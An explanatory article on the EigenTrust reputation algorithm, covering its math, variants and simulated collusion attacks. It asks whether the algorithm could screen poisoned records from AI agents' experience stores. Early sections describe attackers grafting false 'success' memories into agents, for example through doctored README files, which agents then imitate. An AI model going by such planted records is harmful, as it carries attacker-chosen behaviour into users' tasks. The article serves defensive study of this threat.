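# EigenTrust and the filtering of poisoned agent memories

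## Reputation systems and agent experience stores

EigenTrust is an algorithm for peer-to-peer networks, in which people fetch files directly from one another's computers. It scores how far each member can be trusted, based on the ratings members give each other, and ratings from well-trusted members count for more. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it when fake files were widespread on file-sharing networks. Some AI agents now have a similar problem. They keep a lasting memory of completed tasks, look up those that resemble the current one, and imitate what worked before. If an attacker gets a false record of success into that memory, the agent may imitate that too. Whether EigenTrust's method could screen such memories depends on how closely the two situations match.

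### Files from strangers

In a peer-to-peer network, members, called peers, download files from each other's computers rather than from a central store. Under EigenTrust, each peer both supplies files and rates the ones it downloads.

In KaZaA, the most popular file-sharing system of 2004, each user's program connected at startup to a better-equipped peer called a supernode and sent it the titles, artists and keywords of the files on offer. When a user searched, the supernode returned a list of matching files with the addresses of the computers holding them, and sometimes passed the query on to other supernodes. The user then downloaded the file directly from one of those computers. According to *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues, more than 3 million active users were sharing over 5,000 terabytes on a typical day.

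Users could not tell from that exchange whether a file matched its label, because the supernode matched keywords supplied by whoever offered the file. Peers were also anonymous, so they could send out junk without consequences. Kamvar and colleagues describe malicious peers that answered virtually any query with a decoy. Some of the decoys came from companies such as Overpeer, which record labels hired to make damaged copies of new songs and release them in bulk. Users downloaded the copies into the same folder they shared from, and so passed them on.

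Liang and colleagues measured pollution on KaZaA by querying nearly all of its supernodes for seven recent chart songs. They tested whether each common version would play and whether its length was within 10% of the official recording's. For many of the songs, more than half the copies failed. For Beyoncé's "Naughty Girl", 73% of copies among the 500 most common versions failed, which slightly underestimates the pollution because listening to the files that passed turned up more fakes. Three of five older hits had under 2% polluted copies. Careless copying would not produce such a gap between new and old songs, and the researchers attributed most of the pollution to sabotage.

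KaZaA let users rate the files in their own shared folders as excellent, average, poor or fit only for deletion, and it combined the ratings on all identical copies. Fewer than 2% of copies were rated, and the person rating a file was the person offering it. The more heavily polluted songs also had more fakes among their well-rated copies, so Liang and colleagues concluded that polluters were rating their own fakes highly. A polluter could also always release a new version faster than users could mark down the old one. Largely for this last reason, Kamvar and colleagues had already argued that a network should identify bad peers rather than individual bad files, since a malicious peer can make any number of fake files but they all come from the same peer.

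### Turning past ratings into a guide

A reputation system collects feedback on how each member behaved in earlier dealings, combines it, and passes the result to whoever is about to deal with that member. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) uses essentially this definition for a family of methods that includes PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links between them.

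The auction site eBay ran one of the earliest reputation systems on the internet, and it used simple arithmetic. After a sale, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and leave a one-line comment. The site displayed each member's score, which was the number of distinct users who had left them positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. A seller with 100 satisfied customers and three dissatisfied ones had a score of 97.

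*Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) shows why strangers trading online needed reputation scores. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 sellers for five months of 1999 and found that 89% of buyer–seller pairs did business exactly once. A buyer who learned that a seller was dishonest was therefore rarely the next person to need that information. Ratings passed it on to other buyers and had some predictive value. In their statistical model, a new seller with no feedback had a 1.91% chance of receiving a neutral or negative comment on the next sale, compared with 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints.

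The sum discarded useful information, though. Three complaints against those 100 positives lowered the eBay score by only three points but roughly tripled the predicted risk, to 0.53%. Buyers commented on about half of all sales, and 99.1% of the comments were positive. Because complaints were so rare, each one should have counted for more than a simple subtraction allowed. A plain sum also counts every rater equally, so praise from a seller's friends raised the score as much as praise from strangers. Resnick and Zeckhauser noted that sellers might ask friends to inflate their profiles.

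EigenTrust starts from nearly the same arithmetic but keeps track of who gave each rating. One peer's local trust in another is a score based only on their direct dealings. If peer A has had ten good downloads from peer B and two bad ones, A's local trust in B is 10 − 2 = 8. Most peers have dealt with very few others, so local trust alone leaves nearly the whole network unrated. EigenTrust therefore relies on transitive trust: if A trusts B, and B trusts C, then A has some reason to trust C. It applies this across the network to combine everyone's local trust into a single global trust score for each peer.

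Kamvar and colleagues base transitive trust on the assumption that a peer who supplies genuine files will probably also rate others truthfully. That is plausible for ordinary users, but an attacker has good reason to supply genuine files and then lie in the ratings.

Attackers can also form a malicious collective, a group of peers who rate one another highly to raise their scores. A single attacker can do the same through a Sybil attack, posing as many separate identities, so ten good ratings are strong evidence only if they come from ten different parties. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Asking established members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because Douceur also proved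 that attackers who control enough accepted identities can vouch for an unlimited number of false ones.

### How an agent stores and reuses its experience

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, running code, reading files or calling other software along the way. The model does not change from one task to the next, so anything the agent carries over must be stored outside it. An experience store is the part of that storage that holds records of past tasks and how the agent solved them. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish this kind of memory from stored facts, such as a user's preferences, and from stored procedures that the agent loads and follows directly.

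*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes how agents like those of MetaGPT, a framework for building software with language models, save and reuse their experience. When a user makes a request, the agent searches its store for records of similar requests and places them in the model's prompt as worked examples. If the task counts as a success, the agent saves the request *q* with the trace *R* of how it handled it, so the store *M* becomes *M* ∪ {(*q*, *R*)}. The store persists on disk, so later sessions start with everything that earlier ones saved.

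Experience stores differ in what they keep and when agents consult them. One record printed in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) begins with a note on when to use it (a user wants to check the state of the market and place or cancel an order), followed by numbered steps: get the current time, update the market status, and place the order if the market is open. *DELTAMEM* (2026) has a language model condense a successful shopping run into a short example for future agents to imitate, keeping the actions that contributed to the purchase and dropping failed attempts. This makes the example a better lesson but removes detail that someone checking the record later might have wanted. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), the agent can look up past runs once at the start of a task or repeatedly during it.

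The judgment of success decides what enters the store. According to *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), methods of this kind rely largely on the final outcome of a task, or on signals derived from it. An outcome shows how a run ended, but much less about how the agent got there. For example, an agent that skips every check on a dataset may still produce a file that looks clean.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how the rule for adding to an agent's memory affects its performance by changing only that rule. One agent answered questions about hospital records. With a fixed set of 100 starting examples, it was right 16.9% of the time. Storing every run, good or bad, lowered its accuracy to 13.0%. Letting a language model decide which runs to keep raised it to 31.4%, and keeping only runs whose output matched the known correct answer raised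 it to 38.9%. For a driving agent, letting a language model choose lowered the success rate from 40.5% with no additions to 37.0%. Checking against the correct answers raised it to 50.9%, but agents in use seldom have those answers.

Bad records do such damage because of a tendency that Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The more closely a new request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent may then save the repeated mistake as a new record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer loop in agents that also store general rules drawn from their runs. Deleting a faulty rule may not get rid of it, because the runs that followed it are still stored and the agent can infer the same rule from them again. The paper's own design keeps only the runs and outcomes, which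 preserve what happened "without certifying" that the agent's actions were correct.

### Choosing which records to retrieve

A store may hold thousands of records, but a prompt has room for only a few, so the agent has to choose. In the experiments above, the hospital agent retrieved four records at a time and the driving agent retrieved one. Agents nearly always choose records by similarity, which has two common measures.

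Word overlap is the older method. The standard formula, BM25, raises a record's score for each word it shares with the request, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for the record's length. It works well when the request contains a distinctive term, such as a function name, and badly when the request and the record describe the same job in different words.

Embedding similarity deals with that second case. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Fill in the blanks in this table" and "handle missing values in a spreadsheet" share almost no words, but their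 embeddings should be close together. The agents that Srivastava and He studied run both searches and use every record that either one returns.

Both measures indicate what a record is about, but not whether its method was sound. *Remember Me, Refine Me* compares the new request only with each record's note on when to use it, so a record whose steps repair a dataset would rank equally with one whose steps quietly delete half of it if their notes matched. When the search also covers the steps, as in the index that Srivastava and He built, it treats them only as more text to match, and whoever supplied that text could choose the words. *ExpWeaver* (2026) makes a milder version of this criticism, that similar experiences are not necessarily beneficial, and has the model learn which ones to draw on. This may well improve results on ordinary tasks, but it does not establish where a record came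 from.

The origin of a memory matters because agents read material that strangers wrote. An attacker can lead an agent to record a false or unsafe "success" in its own store, for instance through a doctored README file, the introductory document that accompanies a piece of software. This record, called a grafted memory, looks like any other in the store. Its provenance, meaning who wrote it and which inputs it derives from, could distinguish it, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. Knowing who wrote a memory is also of little use in an experience store, because the agent wrote every record.

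EigenTrust filters the suppliers in a file network using ratings from other peers, along with a few peers that the designers choose to trust from the start, on grounds outside the ratings. An agent with an experience store supplies every record itself and is often the only judge of its own success, much like a KaZaA user rating the files in their own folder. If the agent counts as a single peer, all its records get the same score and the filter removes nothing. Whether EigenTrust works for agent memory therefore depends on how these roles are reassigned. The system would have to score something smaller than the agent, perhaps each record or the document the agent was reading when it wrote the record. The ratings would have to come from somewhere other than the agent's first verdict, and someone would have to decide what to trust before any ratings exist.

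## How EigenTrust turns ratings into trust values

A file-sharing network of four peers is enough to show EigenTrust's whole calculation. Peer 1 is pre-trusted and peer 2 is an ordinary user. Peers 3 and 4 form a malicious collective, although peer 3 has supplied peer 2 with a couple of genuine files.

### An equal amount of trust for every peer to hand out

The calculation starts from peer *i*'s local trust in peer *j*, its satisfactory downloads from that peer minus its unsatisfactory ones:

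*s*ᵢⱼ = sat(*i*, *j*) − unsat(*i*, *j*).

Suppose peer 2's local trust is 6 for peer 1, 2 for peer 3 and −5 for peer 4, which has sent it only junk. Peers 3 and 4 each report a million good downloads from the other. No other peer took part in those downloads, so none can contradict the reports. If the system added up local trust, the two colluders would outrank every other peer.

Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by normalising, which here means converting each peer's ratings into shares of a fixed total:

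*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

The numerator replaces any negative local trust with zero, and the denominator adds up peer *i*'s positive local trust values. Peer 2 therefore gives 6/8 = 0.75 of its trust to peer 1, 2/8 = 0.25 to peer 3 and nothing to peer 4. Peer 3 gives all its trust to peer 4, as it would have after reporting a single good download. Every peer can decide only how to divide one unit of trust. The weight of that unit depends on the peer's own global trust, which comes from other peers.

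Normalising also keeps the total of the global scores the same from one round of the calculation to the next, because each peer's shares add up to 1. The network therefore never has to rescale the scores, which would be impractical at every round in a large network with no central computer.

### Asking friends, then friends of friends

Peer 1 has downloaded only from peer 2, so its own ratings give it no view of peer 3. It can ask peer 2, and weight the answer by how far it trusts peer 2. In general, peer *i*'s second-hand trust in peer *k* is

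*t*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼₖ,

which for peers 1 and 3 gives 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. If *C* is the table with *c*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*, and *c*ᵢ is the list of peer *i*'s own shares, then one round of asking amounts to multiplying that list by *C*ᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Asking friends of friends means multiplying again, and after *n* rounds peer *i* has (*C*ᵀ)ⁿ*c*ᵢ.

After enough rounds, peer *i* has heard from the whole network. If the table is irreducible and aperiodic, the trust values also converge, and every peer gets the same values regardless of whom it asked first. Irreducible means that a chain of positive trust leads from every peer to every other. Aperiodic means that trust is not forced to move in a fixed cycle, such as back and forth between two groups.

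The resulting list of scores, *t*, does not change after another round of asking, so *t* = *C*ᵀ*t*. This list is the left principal eigenvector of *C*, which gives EigenTrust its name. For a single peer, *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ, so a peer's global trust is the sum of the shares others give it, each multiplied by the giver's own global trust. Because every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess, such as equal scores for everyone, and repeats the multiplication until the numbers stop changing.

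The same scores can be understood more intuitively as the result of a random walk through the network. A walker at peer *i* moves to peer *j* with probability *c*ᵢⱼ, and over a long walk, the fraction of time spent at each peer is that peer's global trust. PageRank uses the same model, with a reader who follows random links from page to page.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to combine language models' judgments of one another's answers against a written set of values, such as kindness. In this version, the walk passes the role of judge from model to model. Each model's score is the proportion of time it would serve as judge if every judge appointed as its successor the model whose answer it thought best. The score only makes sense if a model that behaves well by some standard also judges well by it. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but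 doubt it for plainspokenness. EigenTrust similarly assumes that peers who supply genuine files are honest raters.

In the four-peer network, the walk eventually gets trapped between the two colluders. It moves from peer 2 to peer 3 one time in four, and from there it can only go to peer 4 and back, because the colluders trust nobody else. Each time trust passes from peer 1 to peer 2 and onwards, a quarter of what the honest peers still hold goes to the colluders. After ten such trips, peers 1 and 2 together hold less than 6% of the total, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The network breaks both conditions, since no chain of trust leads back out of the collective and trust moves in a two-step cycle. If the calculation begins with all the trust at peer 1, it never settles, and the colluders eventually pass almost all of it back and forth between them.

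### Three uses for the pre-trusted peers

The remedy is to add some trust that does not come from ratings. Kamvar and colleagues suggest trusting a network's designers and earliest users in advance, since they have less reason than most to harm it. This prior trust is a distribution *p* that gives each pre-trusted peer an equal share and everyone else zero. In the example, *p* is 1 for peer 1 and 0 for the others.

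EigenTrust uses *p* as its initial guess because the calculation generally converges faster from *p* than from equal scores when malicious peers are present. It also uses *p* when a peer has downloaded nothing or has no positive local trust in anyone. In those cases, the formula for the peer's shares would divide zero by zero, so the system assigns all of that peer's trust to the pre-trusted peers.

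The use that matters most against collusion is in the update itself. The full rule is

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a* *p*,

where *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of scores after *k* rounds and *a* is the restart weight, a number between 0 and 1. In each round a fraction 1 − *a* of all trust moves along the ratings, and the remaining fraction *a* goes back to the pre-trusted peers. For the person wandering through the network, this means jumping to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a* at every step. It has the same effect as making every peer give a share *a* of its trust to the pre-trusted peers, and colluders cannot opt out.

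The restart also guarantees that the calculation settles. In every round, the gap between the scores from two different initial guesses shrinks to at most 1 − *a* times its previous size, so the initial guess affects only how long the calculation takes. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores practically stopped changing in fewer than ten rounds.

With *a* = 0.15, the final scores of the honest peers in the example follow from two equations. Peer 2 receives trust only from peer 1, so *t*₂ = 0.85*t*₁. Peer 1 receives the restart plus three-quarters of what peer 2 passes on, so *t*₁ = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.75 × *t*₂. Solving these gives *t*₁ = 0.327 and *t*₂ = 0.278. The equations for the colluders are *t*₃ = 0.85 × (0.25*t*₂ + *t*₄) and *t*₄ = 0.85*t*₃, which give *t*₃ = 0.213 and *t*₄ = 0.181.

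| Restart weight *a* | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 | Colluders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from equal initial scores) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.327 | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.181 | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.077 |

With the restart, the colluders no longer hold all the trust, but at *a* = 0.15 they still hold almost two-fifths of it. They got it through a single honest rating, which passes them a quarter of peer 2's trust. Without that rating, they would have ended with no trust at any restart weight above zero, however highly they rated each other. Once they receive some trust, they can pass it among themselves until the restarts remove it, and there is a general limit on how much a collective can hold this way.

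A higher restart weight makes the collective lose trust faster, but it also makes the ratings count for less. Raising *a* from 0.15 to 0.5 nearly doubles peer 1's score, even though peer 1 has supplied no additional files. At *a* = 1, the scores would equal *p* and the ratings would have no effect. Kamvar and colleagues specify only that *a* is a constant less than 1, so whoever runs the system has to choose a value that balances these effects.

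### Choosing whom to trust in advance

The protection fails if the designers trust the wrong peer. If they split the prior trust equally between peers 1 and 3, the colluders' total at *a* = 0.15 rises from 0.394 to 0.697. Raising the restart weight to 0.5 lowers it only to 0.538, because half of every restart goes directly to the collective. Kamvar and colleagues therefore insist that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious collective, and they suggest choosing very few.

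*Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) makes the opposite recommendation, based on simulations of attackers who try to raise their own scores. Such an attacker gained less when the system trusted more users in advance, provided that the attacker was not one of them. But that system gives every pre-trusted user a full starting score, so adding users increases the total prior trust, whereas EigenTrust divides a fixed amount among its pre-trusted peers. In EigenTrust, a larger group makes a bad choice more likely, but each bad choice does less damage because it receives a smaller share of the restarts, such as a tenth in a group of ten instead of a third in a group of three.

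Even a good choice of pre-trusted peers favours some honest peers over others. Trust diminishes with distance from the pre-trusted peers, because each further step carries another chance of a restart. With a single pre-trusted peer and *a* = 0.15, all the peers five or more links away from it can together hold at most 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the total. Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012), in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, object that EigenTrust ranks peers near the pre-trusted ones above those further away. This would disadvantage a community of honest users with few links to the pre-trusted peers. Chiluka and colleagues propose that each user choose their own trusted peers from a social network, which replaces the single global score with a personal one.

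Others keep a shared score but change where the prior trust comes from. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes a variant for networks of AI agents that calculates *p* separately for each topic, from evidence of accountability and from the agents' conduct in other topics, because an agent may be reliable when exchanging low-risk information but unreliable in high-value transactions. The variant removes the fixed list of trusted parties, but attackers can try to influence the evidence. In an extension of their method, Chang and colleagues restart the walk using scores derived from human judgments of the same language models. This is closer to the original idea, because the human judgments do not depend on how the models rate one another.

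### Calculating the scores without a central computer

So far the calculation has assumed a central computer that knows every rating. A peer-to-peer network has none, but the rule splits up neatly. Peer *i*'s new score is

*t*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) + *a* *p*ᵢ,

and it depends only on peers who have downloaded from peer *i*, since everyone else's share for it is zero. In the simplest distributed version, each peer works out its own score. It then sends every peer it has downloaded from that peer's share of the score, waits for the corresponding messages from its own downloaders, and repeats. Most peers have dealt with few others, so there are few messages. For very active networks, Kamvar and colleagues suggest capping the number of ratings each peer reports, and in preliminary simulations this worked about as well as using them all.

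If each peer calculated its own trust value, a malicious peer could report a falsely high one. The secure version of EigenTrust assigns the calculation to several other peers, called score managers. The network chooses them using a distributed hash table, which divides a coordinate space among the peers so that each is responsible for one region. A hash function converts a peer's identifier, such as its internet address, into a point in that space, and the peer responsible for the region containing that point becomes a score manager. Several different hash functions are used to select several managers. Anyone who knows a peer's identifier can repeat the conversion to find its managers.

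A peer's score managers collect the ratings it gives and receives, and calculate its score. A user looking up the score asks all of them and accepts the majority's answer. In a well-designed hash table, newcomers cannot choose their own position, so an attacker cannot become the manager of its own score. The hash is also one-way, which is meant to stop managers from discovering whose score they are calculating and favouring their friends. When a manager leaves the network, it passes its work to a neighbour in the coordinate space.

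This makes cheating unlikely but still possible. If each peer has three managers drawn at random and 10% of all peers are malicious, the chance that at least two of the three are malicious is 2.8%. If 40% are malicious, the chance is 35%. Kamvar and colleagues accept that a single collective making up more than 40% of the network could influence the scores through the vote. This weakness is separate from the one in the four-peer example, where the colluders gained trust even though every sum was correct. The trust formula doesn't depend on how score managers are chosen, so a network could protect the calculation in some other way.

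### Choosing a supplier

Once the scores exist, a user searching for a file must choose among the peers who offer it. Always choosing the peer with the highest score can concentrate requests on one peer. When Kamvar and colleagues tried this rule in a simulated network of 20 honest peers, one peer kept gaining trust until it was on course to serve almost every request it could answer. It was a different peer in each run. Since all 20 were honest, that peer's lead had little to do with its merits. Being chosen more often had earned it more good ratings, which caused it to be chosen even more often.

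The paper's preferred rule is to choose at random among the peers who responded, with probabilities proportional to their scores. With this rule, the busiest of the 20 peers handled 8% of requests, and in other simulations the rule kept out fake files as well as the stricter one did. If a download turns out to be fake, the user removes that peer from the list and draws again.

A purely proportional rule would never choose newcomers, because a peer that nobody has rated has a global trust of zero. The system therefore reserves a 10% chance for responding peers whose score is zero. Suppose peers 1 and 3 from the example and a new peer 5 all offer the same file. With the scores for *a* = 0.15, peer 5 gets the request 10% of the time, peer 1 about 55% and peer 3 about 35%. If peer 5 supplies a genuine file to a peer that already has some trust, it receives a share of that peer's trust and its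 score rises above zero.

Kamvar and colleagues chose 10% based on experience. A lower figure would leave honest newcomers waiting longer, and a higher one would send more users to malicious peers, many of whom also have a score of zero. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) lists the lack of a meaningful starting score among EigenTrust's main shortcomings. Its system, RepuLink, lets existing members endorse a newcomer, who then starts with a score that reflects the endorsers' reputations. RepuLink lowers the endorsers' reputations if the members they endorsed later receive bad ratings.

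### What normalisation loses

Peer 2 received only bad files from peer 4, but its share for peer 4 is zero, the same as for a peer it has never met. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their formula. A bad rating can cancel good ratings that the same peer gave the same supplier, but it cannot offset good ratings from other peers. Suppose peer 1, the one peer the designers trust, downloads ten fakes from peer 3. Its local trust in peer 3 falls to −10, the formula turns that into zero, and peer 1 still gives its whole unit of trust to peer 2. None of the scores in the table changes, and the colluders still hold 0.394 of the total at *a* = 0.15.

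Users can partly protect themselves by mixing the global scores with their own shares when they choose a supplier. Kamvar and colleagues suggest the blend *dt* + (1 − *d*)*c*, with *d* between 0 and 1. This favours suppliers that have sent the user good files, but a known cheat and a stranger with the same global score still get the same blended score, because the user's own share for both is zero.

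Even before normalisation, the subtraction discards the number of downloads. In *EigenTrust++*, Fan, Liu and colleagues compare three suppliers: one with 10,000 good files and 9,980 bad ones, one with 100 good and 80 bad, and one with 20 good and none bad. All three get a local trust of 20. RepuLink corrects this by dividing the difference by the total number of ratings (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), which turns the three scores into roughly 0.001, 0.11 and 1. It then replaces negative values with zero, as EigenTrust does, so a supplier with more bad ratings than good still gets the same score as one with no ratings.

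Wu and Konstantinidis compared EigenTrust and RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites, without using endorsements. Given one user with a high reputation and one with a low reputation, EigenTrust ranked the high-reputation user higher 75% of the time on the first site and 67% on the second. RepuLink did so 83% and 84% of the time. The reputations were also derived from the ratings, so these figures measure agreement with another summary of the same data and cannot establish who was honest.

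The other loss is that the scores are only relative. They always add up to 1, so a peer with a high score is more trusted than others but may still be bad. Simone and colleagues illustrate this with a user, Alice, who has rated 1,000 transactions with each of three people. In one case, her ratings of Bob and Charlie are almost all neutral and her ratings of David are mostly bad. In the other, Charlie's ratings are mostly good, Bob's are slightly better than neutral, and David's good and bad ratings balance. EigenTrust divides Alice's trust among the three in the same way in both cases.

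| | First case (good / neutral / bad) | Second case (good / neutral / bad) | EigenTrust share, both cases | Repaired score, first case | Repaired score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 / 999 / 0 | 100 / 900 / 0 | 0.1 | 0.5005 | 0.55 |
| Charlie | 9 / 991 / 0 | 900 / 100 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.5045 | 0.95 |
| David | 0 / 100 / 900 | 200 / 600 / 200 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Awasthi and Singh (2016) point out in *Absolute Trust* that the problem is most serious when every available supplier is bad. If only peers 3 and 4 offer a file, the supplier rule picks one of them with probability proportional to its score, and the user cannot tell from the ranking that it would be better to decline both.

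The repaired scores in the table come from a different way of summarising ratings. Simone and colleagues take the good ratings minus the bad ones, divide by the number of transactions, and shift the result onto a scale from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), with 0.5 as neutral. Call this *A*ₓᵧ for user *y*'s opinion of user *x*. In the notation used above, a user's reputation is then

*r*ₓ = *a* *s*ₓ + (1 − *a*) Σᵧ (*r*ᵧ/ℓ) *A*ₓᵧ,

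where *s*ₓ is now a starting score that the system's owner assigns to *x*, and ℓ is the sum of all reputations. Opinions from reputable users still count for more, since each has the weight *r*ᵧ/ℓ. The weights add up to 1, but the opinions need not, so a user can approve of everybody or of nobody. Simone and colleagues set everyone's opinion of themselves to zero and proved that the equation always has exactly one valid solution. It does need a central authority to collect the ratings, which a marketplace has and a peer-to-peer network lacks.

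EigenTrust gives strangers a score of zero, no higher than a known cheat's, so a cheat gains nothing by coming back under a new name. This protection was one of its design goals, and the repair removes it. Under the repaired rule, users who have never dealt with someone count as neutral. A new account with no starting score therefore has a reputation of about 0.45 when *a* = 0.1, and its own ratings count immediately. Simone and colleagues simulated an attacker who added as many false accounts as there were real users and turned them all against one target. The target kept only about 40% of its reputation.

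Awasthi and Singh use neither normalisation nor pre-trusted peers. A peer's score starts as the average of the ratings it has received, weighted by the raters' own scores. With only one rater, that average would equal the rating however disreputable the rater was, so they combine it with a measure of the raters' standing. The result is an absolute score on the same scale as the ratings, which can show that every available supplier is poor. But if two peers rate only each other and both give the top mark, both receive the top score. EigenTrust would give both zero, as long as neither was pre-trusted and no peer with any trust had rated them well.

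## The attacks EigenTrust was tested against

EigenTrust gives no trust to attackers whom no trusted peer has rated well, so a capable attacker will try to earn some good ratings. Kamvar and colleagues described six threat models (A to F), which range from lone attackers who never supply a genuine file to peers who supply genuine files 99% of the time. They simulated A to D and only discussed E and F.

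### The simulated network

The standard network had 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers, and a number of malicious peers that varied with the experiment. Honest peers supplied a fake file 5% of the time, to allow for the mislabelled and damaged files that people share by accident. A peer looking for a file sent out a query, chose a supplier from the peers that answered, and kept downloading until it had a genuine copy. The system recalculated the global trust scores after every 50 rounds of queries. The results are averages over repeated runs, normally five. For comparison, Kamvar and colleagues ran the same networks with peers choosing suppliers at random.

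The tests also gave the attackers some advantages. Each malicious peer connected to the ten best-connected peers when it joined, while an ordinary honest peer started with two neighbours. Malicious peers answered the most popular 20% of the queries that reached them, and pre-trusted peers only 5%. The networks were small, but Kamvar and colleagues report that their conclusions held in the larger ones they tried.

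### Cheats who supply only fakes

In threat model A, each attacker works alone. It always sends fakes, and it gives good ratings to peers who send it fakes. Kamvar and colleagues varied the attackers' share of the network from 0% to 70%. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were fake. They attributed this mostly to honest peers' mistakes, but in a network without attackers, such mistakes made only 5% of downloads fake. Much of the rest probably came from the system's 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero. Every attacker would have had that score, since no honest peer had any reason to rate one well.

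In threat model B, the attackers form a malicious collective arranged in a ring, with each giving all its trust to the next. This gained them almost nothing. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. On average, users needed nearly eight downloads to get a genuine file when choosing at random and 1.1 with EigenTrust.

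Kamvar and colleagues credit the pre-trusted peers with this result, and say that the ring would otherwise have raised its members' scores considerably. When a network has pre-trusted peers, a ring has no trust to circulate unless an honest peer has rated one of its members well.

The result therefore depends on the attackers never having earned a good rating. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023), in *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services*, simulated an online marketplace where the attackers had earned good ratings before they attacked. All 100 users, including the ten attackers, behaved honestly for the first half of the run. The attackers then formed a collective that sold only defective goods. Their average score rose sharply and EigenTrust sent them more customers, until buyers' complaints gradually brought the score down.

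### What "up to 70% malicious" assumes

Kamvar and colleagues reported in 2003 that EigenTrust works well even when up to 70% of peers form a malicious collective. That figure comes from model B, so it applies only to attackers who never supply a genuine file. They tested subtler attackers only at 27% and 39% of the network.

The tests also assumed that the network calculates every score correctly. A collective of more than about 40% of the network can sway the score managers' majority vote. With three randomly chosen managers per peer, a collective of 70% would control most of the managers for 78% of peers. The 70% result therefore holds only if a trusted party calculates the scores or the calculation is protected in some other way.

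No pre-trusted peer belonged to the collective in these simulations. If one of the three had, the collective would have received a third of the trust distributed at each restart and passed none of it to honest peers, so it would have ended with a third of all the trust, whatever the restart weight.

The simulated users recognised every fake they downloaded and rated it accordingly. KaZaA's real users seldom rated anything. People can hear that a song is damaged, but they may not notice a hidden virus. A fake that passes for genuine earns its supplier a good rating.

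### Buying trust with genuine files

Attackers in threat model C are still a collective, but they sometimes supply genuine files as camouflage. Kamvar and colleagues put 20 of these attackers in a network with 53 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varied how often the attackers supplied genuine files. The attackers did the most damage when half their files were genuine, which led to 28% of all downloads being fake.

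In one run, attackers who supplied genuine files 30% of the time had to upload 1,850 of them to get 5,000 fakes downloaded. Once genuine files made up more than 20% of their uploads, raising that share further added more genuine uploads than fake downloads.

Kamvar and colleagues add that attackers who send more fakes than genuine files will eventually lose all their positive local trust. This is true only where the same two peers deal with each other repeatedly. If ten users each download one file from an attacker and three of the files are genuine, three users will have a local trust of 1 in the attacker and seven will have −1. Normalisation sets the seven negative values to zero, so the attacker keeps its three good ratings.

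In threat model D, some attackers act as spies, who supply only genuine files and give all their trust to the other attackers, who supply only fakes. Users have no reason to give a spy a low rating, so its recommendations keep their weight. With 40 attackers among 103 peers, about 5,000 fake downloads accompanied about 500 genuine uploads. Under model C, the same number of genuine uploads accompanied about 2,500 fake downloads. Kamvar and colleagues thought attackers would probably prefer to use spies against a trust-based network.

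Most of the 5,000 fake downloads may have had little to do with the spies, though. Model D had twice as many attackers as model C, and when none of the 40 were spies, they still achieved almost as many fake downloads, with only about 100 genuine uploads. The paper does not explain why peers meant to send only fakes made any genuine uploads.

In *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019), Fan, Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks more fairly, using 60 honest and 40 malicious peers for each. The camouflaged attackers supplied genuine files 40% of the time, and the spy attack used 20 spies and 20 cheats. Against EigenTrust, camouflage produced 1.4 fake downloads for each genuine upload. The spy attack still did better, producing 1.9, but that was less than twice as many.

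| Fake downloads / attackers' genuine uploads | Camouflage (C) | Spies (D) | Camouflage, some honest ratings | Spies, some honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaTrust | 681 / 483 | 774 / 1,332 | 758 / 551 | 886 / 1,361 |
| EigenTrust | 805 / 578 | 1,488 / 777 | 1,038 / 669 | 1,978 / 1,070 |
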